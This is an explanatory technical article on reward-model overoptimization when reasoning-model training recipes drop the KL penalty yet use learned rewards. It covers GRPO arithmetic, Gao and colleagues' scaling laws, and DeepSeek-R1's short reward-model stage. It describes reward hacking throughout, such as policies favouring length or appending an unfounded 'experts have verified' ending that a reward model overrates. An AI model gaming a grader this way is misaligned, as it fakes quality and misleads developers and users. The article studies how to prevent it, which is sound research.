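# Reward-model overoptimization when reasoning recipes without a KL penalty add learned rewards

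## What did the KL penalty do, and why did reasoning recipes drop it?

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes a response to a prompt, a grader gives the response a numerical score called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Earlier stages of training give the model text to imitate, but reinforcement learning only requires a way to recognize a good response, so nobody has to write one in advance.

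A model trained for long against a grader with systematic errors tends to learn those errors too. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gains reward by exploiting the grader's mistakes instead of doing the task better, and overoptimization when the reward keeps rising during training while the quality it is meant to measure falls.

Developers have usually limited overoptimization with a KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting away from the version that training started from. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), DeepSeek's report on a math model, calls such a penalty the standard approach when the grader is a learned model. In 2025, many teams that built reasoning models (models that write out a long chain of thought before they answer) removed the penalty. Their rewards came from answers that a program could check, so they saw little need for it. Developers have since extended the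 same recipes to general tasks that only another model can grade, which makes overoptimization a concern again.

### The policy and its graders

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, and the model in training, viewed as this distribution, is called the policy. The reference policy is a frozen copy, usually the checkpoint the training run started from, and is used only to measure how far the policy has drifted.

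The simplest grader is a rule or program, and its reward is called a verifiable reward. *DAPO* (2025), a widely copied recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives a reward of 1 when the final answer to a math problem matches the known answer and −1 when it does not. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses 1 and 0. Both teams also adapted their problem sets to suit the rule. The DAPO team had a language model rewrite questions so that every answer is an integer. For example, if the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the new question asks for a + b + c. Hu and colleagues removed multiple-choice questions and proofs, which their rule could not grade reliably, so part of the rule's accuracy came from leaving out tasks on which it would have failed.

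For a poem or a piece of advice there is no known answer to match. One option is a reward model, a model that learns from human preferences to give any response a score. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the usual construction. An initial policy writes two responses to each prompt, and a human annotator picks the better one. The reward model R then has to explain these choices under the Bradley–Terry model, which ties the probability of preferring response *a* to response *b* to the difference between their scores:

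$$P(a \succ b \mid q) = \sigma\big(R(q,a) - R(q,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Equal scores mean an even chance that the annotator prefers *a*. If *a* leads by one point, the chance is 73%, and if it leads by three points, 95%. Training minimizes −log σ(R(winner) − R(loser)), averaged over the collected pairs. The loss is about 0.05 for a pair that the model ranks correctly by three points, and about 3.05 if it ranks the same pair wrongly by three points. The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every response to a prompt doesn't change it, and a score of 4 means nothing by itself.

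The other option is an LLM judge, an existing language model that the developer prompts with the question, the scoring criteria and the correct answer, if there is one. The developer takes the verdict from the model's output. A judge can accept a correct answer in an unexpected notation, or assess a proof, where a rule would fail. Rewards from reward models and judges are learned rewards, and both are proxies for a quality that nobody can compute directly.

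### A price on drift

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a policy π, a reference policy and a prompt q it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi(\cdot \mid q)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(o \mid q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o \mid q)}\right]$$

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference, taken over responses drawn from the policy. It is zero if the two distributions agree. For example, if a prompt allows only two responses, the reference gives each a probability of one half, and the policy has moved to 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37. Because the average is over the policy's own responses, the large penalties are for writing things that the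 reference hardly ever wrote.

A penalized run maximizes the expected reward minus a coefficient β times the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy uses some trick in one response out of 100,000 and the trained policy comes to use it every time. The divergence is then at least log 100,000, or about 11.5. At β = 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, the penalty for that much divergence would be 0.46 points of reward, so learning the trick would still improve the objective if it raised the reward by more than that.

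### GRPO, with one group worked through

Most reasoning recipes descend from group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it. For each prompt it samples a group of G responses from the current snapshot of the model, the "old" policy, and compares them with one another. The objective to maximize is

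$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\underset{i\le G}{\mathrm{mean}}\ \ \underset{t\le |o_i|}{\mathrm{mean}}\ \Big\{\min\big(r_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\big)-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}]\Big\}\right]$$

$$r_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}, \qquad \hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

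The outer mean is over the G responses in the group, and the inner mean is over the tokens in each response. The ratio r is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the batch was sampled. The advantage Â measures how far a response's reward is above or below the group's average.

If a model writes four responses to a math problem and only the first reaches the right answer, the rule gives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. The squared deviations are 0.5625 and three times 0.0625, which add up to 0.75. Dividing by three (one less than the number of responses) and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are 1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. The update raises the probability of every token in the first response with weight 1.5 and lowers that of every token in the other three with weight 0.5, whether the tokens belong to good steps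 or bad ones. Dividing by four instead of three would give advantages of 1.73 and −0.58. Both conventions exist. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives ±0.7071 for a group with rewards 1 and 0, which matches the convention used here. If all four responses are right, every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update.

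Now suppose a reward model scores four responses to a request for advice at 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.4. The same arithmetic gives advantages of 0, −0.93, −0.46 and 1.39. The scores differ by at most half a point, which could easily be noise, but the top response gets almost the same push as the only correct answer did in the math problem. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) objects to dividing by the standard deviation for a related reason, which is that it gives extra weight to questions on which the rewards barely vary. The paper's variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves out the division.

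The β term acts on each token separately. In the gradient that Zhao and colleagues derive, each sampled token has the weight Â + β(π_ref/π − 1). If the reference gave a token a probability of 0.1 and the policy now gives it 0.4, the β term is −0.03 at β = 0.04, which is small next to an advantage of 1.5. If the token's probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.005, the β term is +3.96 when the token is sampled, which outweighs any advantage in the group of four. When all advantages are zero, only the β term remains, and it pulls the policy back toward the reference.

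*DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO with a learned reward model and a KL penalty (β = 0.04). The reasoning recipes of 2025 replaced the reward model with rules and dropped the penalty.

### Three brakes that are easy to confuse

The GRPO objective limits policy change in two ways, with a KL penalty toward the reference policy and with clipping. With ε = 0.2, the objective stops rewarding an increase in a token's probability once it exceeds 20% within a batch. In *DAPO*'s example, a token at 0.01 can rise to 0.012. But the trainer then samples a new batch from the updated model, and the next 20% starts from 0.012. At that pace, the token passes one half after 22 batches, because clipping doesn't limit the total change since the run began. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) also ties clipping to the old policy and the KL term to the reference, and *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) labels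 them as separate terms in its version of the objective.

The clip does nothing if the trainer makes only one update per batch, because the current and old policies are identical at that point and every ratio equals 1. *DeepSeekMath* made one update per batch, as did Hu and colleagues. The DAPO team made sixteen, so the policies could diverge between updates and the clip could take effect.

The KL term most often confused with the reference penalty measures distance from the policy that sampled the data. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) analyzes an objective of this kind. Its notation differs from the reference penalty's only in the subscript, "old" instead of "ref", but like the clip it only limits how far the model moves from one batch to the next. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) shows why the distinction matters. Its GRPO baseline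 has a KL penalty with β = 0.04, and without it, training under a sparse reward collapsed, with error rising over the run. But these models were trained from scratch with no reference model, and the penalty tied them to their latest snapshot. The result therefore concerns the stability of individual steps, and isn't evidence that GRPO needs a penalty on distance from a starting checkpoint.

The iterative version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* replaces the reference model with the current policy at the start of each round, then keeps it fixed until the next round.

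Setting β to zero in the GRPO objective removes the penalty for distance from the reference model but keeps the clip. Each update can still be small, but many small updates can take the policy far from the reference without penalty.

### Room to move, and a lighter machine

The DAPO team dropped the KL penalty because they judged it unnecessary for long chain-of-thought training, where the model "can diverge significantly from the initial model". In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older practice of training against a reward model, the aim is to adjust a model's behavior without moving it far from where it started. The team's argument rests on this difference in purpose. The report tests its other changes one after another, with scores rising from 30 to 50 points on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard high-school competition, but no step isolates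 the KL term.

Hu and colleagues did compare the options, training a 7-billion-parameter model with a KL term in the loss, with a KL penalty in the reward, and with neither. Training with neither was the most stable, and it gave the best average score on three benchmarks and the strongest growth in response length. A similar comparison on a Llama 3.1 model also favored no KL loss. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compared β = 0.001, one fortieth of DeepSeek's value, with β = 0 in the second stage of a training run. Even this weak penalty pulled the policy back toward the reference model until the divergence was close to zero, and the AIME score barely improved after that.

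The Skywork test was unfavorable to the penalty, though, because the second stage started from a checkpoint that had already been through one stage of reinforcement learning, while the reference was still the original model. The penalty therefore counteracted gains the team had already made. The team could also have avoided this by updating the reference model, as iterative GRPO does, but it set β to zero for all stages of its released models.

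*Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) also omits the KL penalty, "to encourage exploration". *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a fully open family of models, drops it to allow less restricted updates and reports no resulting overoptimization or instability. *GLM-4.5* (2025), from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, excludes it from the reasoning stage without giving a reason. A few lines earlier, the paper stresses that rewards are precise when a program can determine correctness.

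Dropping the KL penalty also saves memory and computation, because the trainer no longer has to keep the frozen reference model available and run it over every sampled token. Liu and colleagues give this as one of their reasons for setting β to zero, and Hu and colleagues add that having one fewer coefficient means less tuning and simpler code. Zhao and colleagues report about half the memory use and half the time per step, but their method also removes other parts of GRPO, so it is unclear how much of the saving comes from dropping the KL term.

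Some recipes kept the KL penalty. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists five projects besides Skywork that dropped the KL loss, and two, Light-R1 and Logic-RL, that kept it and also reported substantial gains. *ZeroGUI* (2025), which trains agents to operate graphical interfaces, keeps the penalty because removing it may let the policy drift, but uses a different estimator of the divergence to get steadier gradients. *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards* (2025) also keeps it, to limit drift and stabilize training when data are scarce.

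It is less clear whether the penalty stabilizes training. *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that only β = 1.0 helped prevent catastrophic updates, and that it lowered performance. The paper also notes that the penalty's gradient has no upper bound, so the abandoned token's +3.96 could grow without limit. Hu and colleagues got their most stable runs with no penalty, but they used PPO with a single policy update per batch, which already makes instability less likely. These results don't show that the penalty is either essential for stability or useless for it.

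### The argument from accuracy, and where it stops

The remaining reason matters most for learned rewards, and Liu and colleagues state it most clearly. A reward model is trained on responses from the reference policy and is accurate on similar ones, so the KL penalty keeps the policy close to them. A rule-based reward only compares the final answer with the known one, so it gives the same result however much the reasoning differs from the reference model's. Distributional shift is then no longer a concern, and the penalty is unnecessary. Zhao and colleagues (2026) make the same argument for rewards that combine correctness and length, both of which a program can measure.

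This seems right about the answer check but a little too generous to the reward as a whole. The Skywork report describes an experiment where the trainer ignored responses that ran past the length limit instead of marking them wrong. The share of cut-off responses rose steadily and overall training accuracy fell, even as accuracy on the finished responses improved, and the team regarded this as a form of reward hacking. *ARMOR* (2026) addresses reasoning runs in which training reward keeps climbing late in training while validation accuracy collapses, so a correct rule applied to the training problems does not guarantee progress on other problems.

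Still, the argument for dropping the KL penalty depends on having a rule-based reward. The DAPO report drops the KL term in one short section and in the next explains that it uses a rule-based reward because reward models usually suffer from reward hacking. Some later work dropped the KL term but used a learned reward. For example, *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) relies on a reward model and sets the KL coefficient β to zero "for simplicity in optimization", citing recent papers that had done the same.

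When the reward comes from a learned reward model, Liu and colleagues' reasoning for dropping the KL penalty becomes a reason to keep it. The Bradley–Terry loss is an average over pairs of responses, and in training those pairs come from the initial policy. A low loss therefore means that the model ranks the initial policy's responses well. Reinforcement learning then changes the policy, so what matters is the loss on the new policy's responses, for which nobody has collected preferences. Suppose the initial policy ends one response in 100,000 by assuring the reader that experts have verified the advice. A data set of 50,000 pairs, or 100,000 responses, contains about one example. The reward model's score for that ending is close to a guess, and if the guess is too high, responses with the ending tend to score above their group's mean and GRPO reinforces it. The ending becomes common, and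 the policy now often produces responses of a kind that was rare in the reward model's training data.

*DeepSeekMath* warns that an old reward model may no longer be enough to supervise the policy as training goes on. Its iterative version of GRPO retrains the reward model on new samples from the policy, mixed with 10% of the older data.

The argument applies less directly to an LLM judge, which usually isn't trained on the reference policy's responses. But someone wrote the judge's prompt and checked its verdicts with ordinary responses in mind, and it makes more mistakes on some kinds of responses than on others. Ackermann and colleagues give the example of a judge that gives a high reward to a wrong answer because of its formatting. They extend the argument for staying close to the initial policy to any proxy trained or designed around that policy's samples, and they warn that leaving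 out the KL penalty risks reward hacking with both reward models and judges.

So the strongest reason for setting β = 0 no longer applies when rewards are learned. The other two reasons still apply, because the penalty limits how much the model can learn by keeping it close to the reference model, and the reference model takes up memory. Ackermann and colleagues, who give the warning, also write that in practice the penalty slows training and may not improve performance.

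## How can a rising learned reward lower quality?

A learned reward and the quality it is meant to measure usually rise together at first. The starting policy's responses have many faults that both a reward model and a person would mark down, such as ignoring half of the question, and fixing them improves both the score and the response. As these faults disappear, more of the remaining ways to raise the score depend on the reward model's errors. The overoptimization curve, which plots reward and quality against the amount of optimization, therefore shows quality rising and then falling while the reward keeps rising.

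### A reward model in place of human judges

Plotting this curve requires measuring true quality at many points, and human judgments cost too much to collect on that scale. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as true quality. For each pair of responses to a prompt, they labeled the one with the higher gold score as better, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They generated 100,000 comparisons and held back a tenth for validation. They then optimized a GPT-3 policy, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, against a proxy and tracked the gold score, which they did not use in the optimization.

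The team compared reinforcement learning with PPO, which changes the policy's weights, to best-of-n sampling, where the policy writes n responses and the one the proxy scores highest becomes the answer. Best-of-n leaves the weights unchanged but changes the distribution of final answers. Its KL divergence from the initial policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and only 10 for n = 60,000. The PPO runs had no KL penalty, except for one set that varied it, so the curves describe the kind of training used in KL-free recipes.

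One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the proxy picked "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it picked a sentence about a tornado stirring up sharp debris. The proxy score rose to 0.90 and the gold score fell to −0.34. With n = 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes with a gold score of 0.55, so single prompts don't follow the curve neatly. The curve appears in averages over many prompts.

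### The two fits and their peaks

Gao and colleagues measured distance from the initial policy as d, the square root of the KL divergence. They found that the average gain in gold score followed a simple formula for each method:

$$\text{gain}_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad \text{gain}_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α and β are constants that the team fitted to the measurements separately for each method. This β is not the penalty coefficient β in the GRPO objective. A larger α means a faster gain, and a larger β means the gain wears off sooner.

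For reinforcement learning, the slope of the curve is α − β log d − β. It reaches zero at

$$d_{\text{peak}} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

where the gain equals β times d. The gain is gone when log d = α/β, which is always e, or about 2.7, times as far out as the peak. Take the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.3. The gold score peaks near d = 10.3, a KL divergence of about 106, with a gain of 3.1. Near d = 28 the gain is gone, and beyond that the policy is worse than when it started.

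In the runs without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly as the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. With the invented values, a run that peaks at step 1,000 would lose its whole gain by about step 2,700. The decline starts gently, though, so a developer who measures quality only occasionally could easily miss its start. At d = 15, around step 1,450, the KL divergence is more than double its value at the peak, but the gain is still 2.8.

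The best-of-n formula peaks at α/(2β) and reaches zero at α/β. The team chose it using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The team did not test the reinforcement learning formula in advance this way, and that formula fails near the start, where its slope is infinite.

PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same gain or the same amount of overoptimization. KL divergence can therefore show how far optimization has gone within one method, but it is a poor way to compare methods. Plotting gold score against proxy score instead made the two methods look much more alike, with PPO reaching the higher peak.

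### Better reward models move the peak

Larger proxy reward models did better. In the reinforcement learning fits, a single α worked for all sizes, while β fell smoothly as the reward model grew. Because the position of the peak depends on the exponential of α/β, a small drop in β moves it much farther out. In the invented example, lowering β from 0.3 to 0.25 moves the peak from d = 10.3 to d = 20.1 and raises the gain there from 3.1 to 5.0.

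Training reward models on more comparisons also led to higher gold scores and less overoptimization, though the constants varied less regularly with data than with model size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Guessing gives a Bradley–Terry loss of log 2, or 0.693, and training on 2,000 comparisons lowered the average loss only to 0.686. Four passes over the same 2,000 lowered it to 0.684, while training on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655, so new data helped much more than repetition.

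Using a larger policy had surprisingly little effect on overoptimization. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and improved less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same. The team tested only these two sizes. They also warn that their models were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and that the fits may not hold for models that can.

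The setup probably makes overoptimization look milder than it would if people judged the outputs. The gold evaluator is also a reward model, so any error it shares with a proxy counts as quality. Its labels also lacked the noise that human annotators add.

### The same curve in other settings

Overoptimization can also occur without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) and similar offline methods train the policy directly on a fixed set of comparisons, with a coefficient that controls how far it may move from the reference policy. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters with three such methods and had GPT-4 judge the models' summaries. Win rates again rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement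 learning fit these win rates well, although a quadratic in d fit them about equally well. The best checkpoint often came after a quarter of one pass through the data when the limits on divergence were loose.

A more recent case involves rubrics, which list criteria for a good response. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) follows a medical training run with an ordinary rubric reward and measures gold scores on questions outside the training distribution. The proxy and gold scores rose together until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. The proxy score kept rising to 72%, but by step 600 the policy was worse than at step 240. In a science run, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

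### Which errors make quality fall

Some errors in a reward model are harmless. If the reward model scores every response five points too high, the order of the responses stays the same, and GRPO removes the extra points when it subtracts the group's mean. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses such a constant error to show that optimizing an imperfect proxy need not make quality rise and then fall. The harm depends on whether the errors favor the behavior that optimization makes more common. The paper also cites an analysis of best-of-n and similar methods in which quality can rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall first and then recover.

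Random noise is less harmless, but it doesn't explain the hump either. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that the expected share of real quality in any extra score is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the two variances are equal, a response that scores two points above average is expected to be only one point better than average. The policy's quality rises less than its reward, but a higher score still means higher expected quality, so optimization never makes the policy worse.

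Since their gold scores did fall, Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors must have another structure. One possibility is heavy-tailed noise, in which very large errors are fairly common. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that a KL penalty does not mitigate such errors. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is the policy's drift away from the reward model's training data. In their example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the reward model learns to favor length. At first, this preference makes the policy's answers more complete. At some point extra length stops helping, but the reward model was not trained on answers that long and still scores them higher.

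This also suggests why a larger reward model reduces β. Gao and colleagues interpret β mostly as a measure of failures on unfamiliar responses, so they see its decline with size as a gain in robustness. They connect ordinary noise with α, because noise makes each extra point of proxy reward improve quality less but doesn't make quality fall.

### Where the objective leads

The curves describe what happens along the way. For the penalized objective, one can also calculate where training would end if it ran to the optimum. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the answer. With reward R and penalty coefficient β, the best possible policy is

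$$\pi^*(o \mid q) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o \mid q)\, \exp\!\big(R(q,o)/\beta\big)$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The optimum starts from the reference policy and multiplies each response's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score.

The proof is short. As *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) sets it out, the penalized objective for any policy π equals

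$$\beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never positive and is zero only if π equals π*, so π* is the unique maximizer.

The exponential makes the optimum very sensitive to β. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. A one-point lead in reward multiplies the odds of one response over another by about 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. When β is very low, such as 0.001, effectively only one solution remains.

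Suppose a prompt has three kinds of response. A flawed one has a reference probability of 0.001, and the reward model gives it a score of 3. A good one has a probability of 0.5 and a score of 2. All the rest, with a combined probability of 0.499, score 0. Suppose also that the scores are accurate except for the flawed response, whose true quality is 0. The optimal policy then looks like this:

| β | Flawed response | Good response | Average score | Average quality | KL divergence |
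|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.1% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5% | 87.7% | 1.77 | 1.75 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.4% | 96.8% | 1.98 | 1.94 | 0.62 |
| 0.2 | 22.9% | 77.1% | 2.23 | 1.54 | 1.58 |
| 0.1 | 97.8% | 2.2% | 2.98 | 0.04 | 6.66 |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0% | 3.00 | 0 | 6.91 |

The average score rises steadily down the table, while average quality rises to nearly 2 and then collapses. A single overrated response can therefore produce an overoptimization curve. At β = 1, the penalty nearly eliminates the problem because the flawed response is too rare under the reference policy for its higher score to compensate. As β falls, the flawed response becomes more likely than the good one at about β = 0.16. At β = 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, the good response would have a probability of less than one in 100 million.

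These numbers don't carry over directly to GRPO, which divides rewards by the group's standard deviation and so changes their size relative to the penalty. But the general pattern doesn't depend on the exact numbers. A weak penalty still leaves a definite optimum, which can put almost all its probability on a response that the reward model overrates. Korbak and colleagues note that with no penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or shares it among several if they tie.

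### Why a finite run may stop short

Real training runs end long before they reach this optimum, so setting β to zero doesn't guarantee that the flawed response takes over.

The policy has to write the flawed response before the trainer can reinforce it. At a probability of 0.001, a group of 16 responses contains it about 1.6% of the time. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) describes how a response's probability also affects the speed of learning. In its idealized model of policy-gradient training, the push on each response is its advantage over the average reward multiplied by its current probability. The reference policy's average score in the example is about 1, so the flawed response has an advantage of about 2 and the good one about 1. Multiplying by their probabilities gives pushes of 0.002 and 0.5. The good response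 starts with a push about 250 times as strong, which is one reason quality can improve for a long time before a rare flaw spreads.

Two features of real training can shorten this delay. A language model can carry a pattern, such as a reassuring ending, from one prompt to thousands of others, whereas Sinha and colleagues' model treats each response as a separate item. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, so a response that outscores 15 tied ones gets an advantage of 3.75, however small its lead.

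A reward model can also slow training if it gives the initial policy's responses nearly equal scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that both the proxy reward and the true reward then rise slowly under policy-gradient training, because the objective is almost flat around the starting point. This can happen even with an accurate reward model, since it can rank responses correctly and still separate them by tiny margins. GRPO should partly offset the effect because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards.

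Training a policy on its own samples also tends to keep it near its starting point. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained 3-billion-parameter language models using GRPO with no KL penalty and compared them with models trained on example answers. At the same accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models had moved less in KL divergence and lost less of their earlier ability. They suggest that reinforcement learning reweights responses the model already finds reasonably likely, whereas example answers can pull it toward an arbitrary distribution.

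Shenfeld and colleagues, however, rewarded only success or failure, which probably matters. According to GX-Chen and colleagues, the optimum under a KL penalty keeps the reference policy's relative probabilities for equally rewarded responses. If every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong one 0, then as the penalty coefficient β approaches zero, the optimum becomes the reference policy restricted to correct answers. For a model that is already right a quarter of the time, that optimum is at a KL divergence of only log 4, or about 1.4, from the reference. A reward model's scores rarely tie, so even a good policy can nearly always raise its reward by moving further. Shenfeld and colleagues' result is therefore weak evidence about how far a policy would drift under a reward model.

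### How much optimization the data can support

A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, and past some point further optimization can only exploit what it didn't learn. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, work out how that point depends on the amount of data. For M comparisons and a divergence budget K, the largest KL divergence from the reference policy that the optimizer may use, they find that the achievable gain in true quality scales as

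$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

The intuition comes from picking the best of many random draws. Suppose response quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If N is large, the best of N responses lies roughly σ√(2 log N) above the average. Choosing it produces a KL divergence of about log N − 1, so the gain grows as the square root of the KL divergence. But this assumes that the optimizer knows which response is best. A data set of M comparisons covers at most 2M responses and carries no information about the others. Even perfect use of the data therefore can't beat picking the best of those 2M, which is about σ√(2 log 2M) above average. The lower of the two limits determines the gain. The full bound also accounts for only some of the responses in the data being relevant to any one prompt.

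Under the law, to double the amount of useful divergence, a developer has to square the number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million. The achievable gain then rises by only about 41%.

In the theory, increasing the budget beyond log M neither raises nor lowers quality. The proxy in the proof gives an average score to any response the data provide no information about, so optimization does not favor it. A trained reward model instead extrapolates to such responses. When it scores some of them too high, further optimization favors them, and quality falls instead of leveling off.

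Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with an updated version of Gao and colleagues' design. Their gold evaluator was a reward model with 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. A fixed policy with 4 billion parameters wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the team paired these responses into 300,000 comparisons. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then measured the highest gold score that best-of-N sampling with that proxy reached on 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192.

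The peak gain closely followed the predicted curve, √(log M). For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation across ten data sizes, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, and fitted slightly better than √(log M) when that proxy was trained on noisy labels. For the two larger proxies with noise-free labels, statistical tests favored √(log M). The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that returns to data are roughly logarithmic, and weaker evidence for the exact form.

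The trend held, with a somewhat looser fit, both when added noise changed about a third of the labels and when policy tilting replaced best-of-N. Policy tilting applies the closed-form optimum directly, reweighting the 8,192 sampled responses to each prompt by the exponential of their proxy scores.

Sampling and reweighting don't train a policy, and Aouad and colleagues leave that test to future work. Both procedures can only choose among responses that the reference policy wrote, while a policy trained with GRPO can move on to responses that its starting checkpoint would almost never produce. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, PPO also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain. The law is therefore a reasonable guide to how slowly the benefit of more comparisons grows, but a developer can't copy log M into a GRPO run as a KL limit.

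## Which recipes add learned rewards, and how do they limit them?

There is no formula for how long to train against a learned reward, so teams rely on judgment and on what they learned from their own failures. Most keep the learned-reward stage short or run it late, and some combine several graders. The KL penalty has only a small role in limiting these rewards. Reports usually give its coefficient for stages with verifiable rewards but not for the stage with a reward model, where it would matter most.

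### DeepSeek-R1's last 400 steps

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two reasoning models. DeepSeek trained the first, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for 10,400 steps on tasks such as math, code and logic, using only rule-based rewards. The team avoided learned reward models for R1-Zero because they had seen policies hack them in large-scale training, and because retraining them takes substantial computation. The second model, DeepSeek-R1, also had to handle writing, role-play and other tasks that no rule can grade, so its last stage of reinforcement learning added reward models.

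DeepSeek kept the KL penalty, which many later recipes dropped. For R1-Zero and the first reinforcement learning stage of R1, the team set the coefficient to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. Both choices weaken the penalty. At this coefficient, the penalty for the one-in-100,000 trick described earlier falls from 0.46 points of reward to about 0.01. After each replacement, the penalty also no longer counts how far the policy had already moved. R1's second stage added reward models. The team writes that this stage "retains most of the parameters" of the first, but does not restate the KL coefficient.

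The helpfulness reward model was trained on preferences from DeepSeek-V3, an earlier chat model, which compared two responses to each prompt four times, with their order randomized to reduce position bias. The team averaged the four judgments and kept only pairs with a clear winner, which left 66,000. They also kept the lengths of preferred and rejected responses similar across the data set so that the reward model wouldn't learn to favor length. The helpfulness model scored only the final answer, not the reasoning. A separate safety model, trained on responses labeled safe or unsafe for 106,000 prompts, scored both the reasoning and the answer.

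The second stage lasted 1,700 steps. Reasoning problems kept their rule-based rewards, and the team added general prompts and preference rewards only for the final 400 steps, because they had found that longer training on these rewards may lead to reward hacking. A supplementary figure shows reward hacking with the helpfulness model. As training continued, the reward rose while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell.

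The figure shows damage to a skill other than the one the reward was meant to measure. It doesn't plot an independent measure of helpfulness, so it isn't quite the overoptimization curve from Gao and colleagues' experiments. Still, a developer who watched only the reward would have missed the decline.

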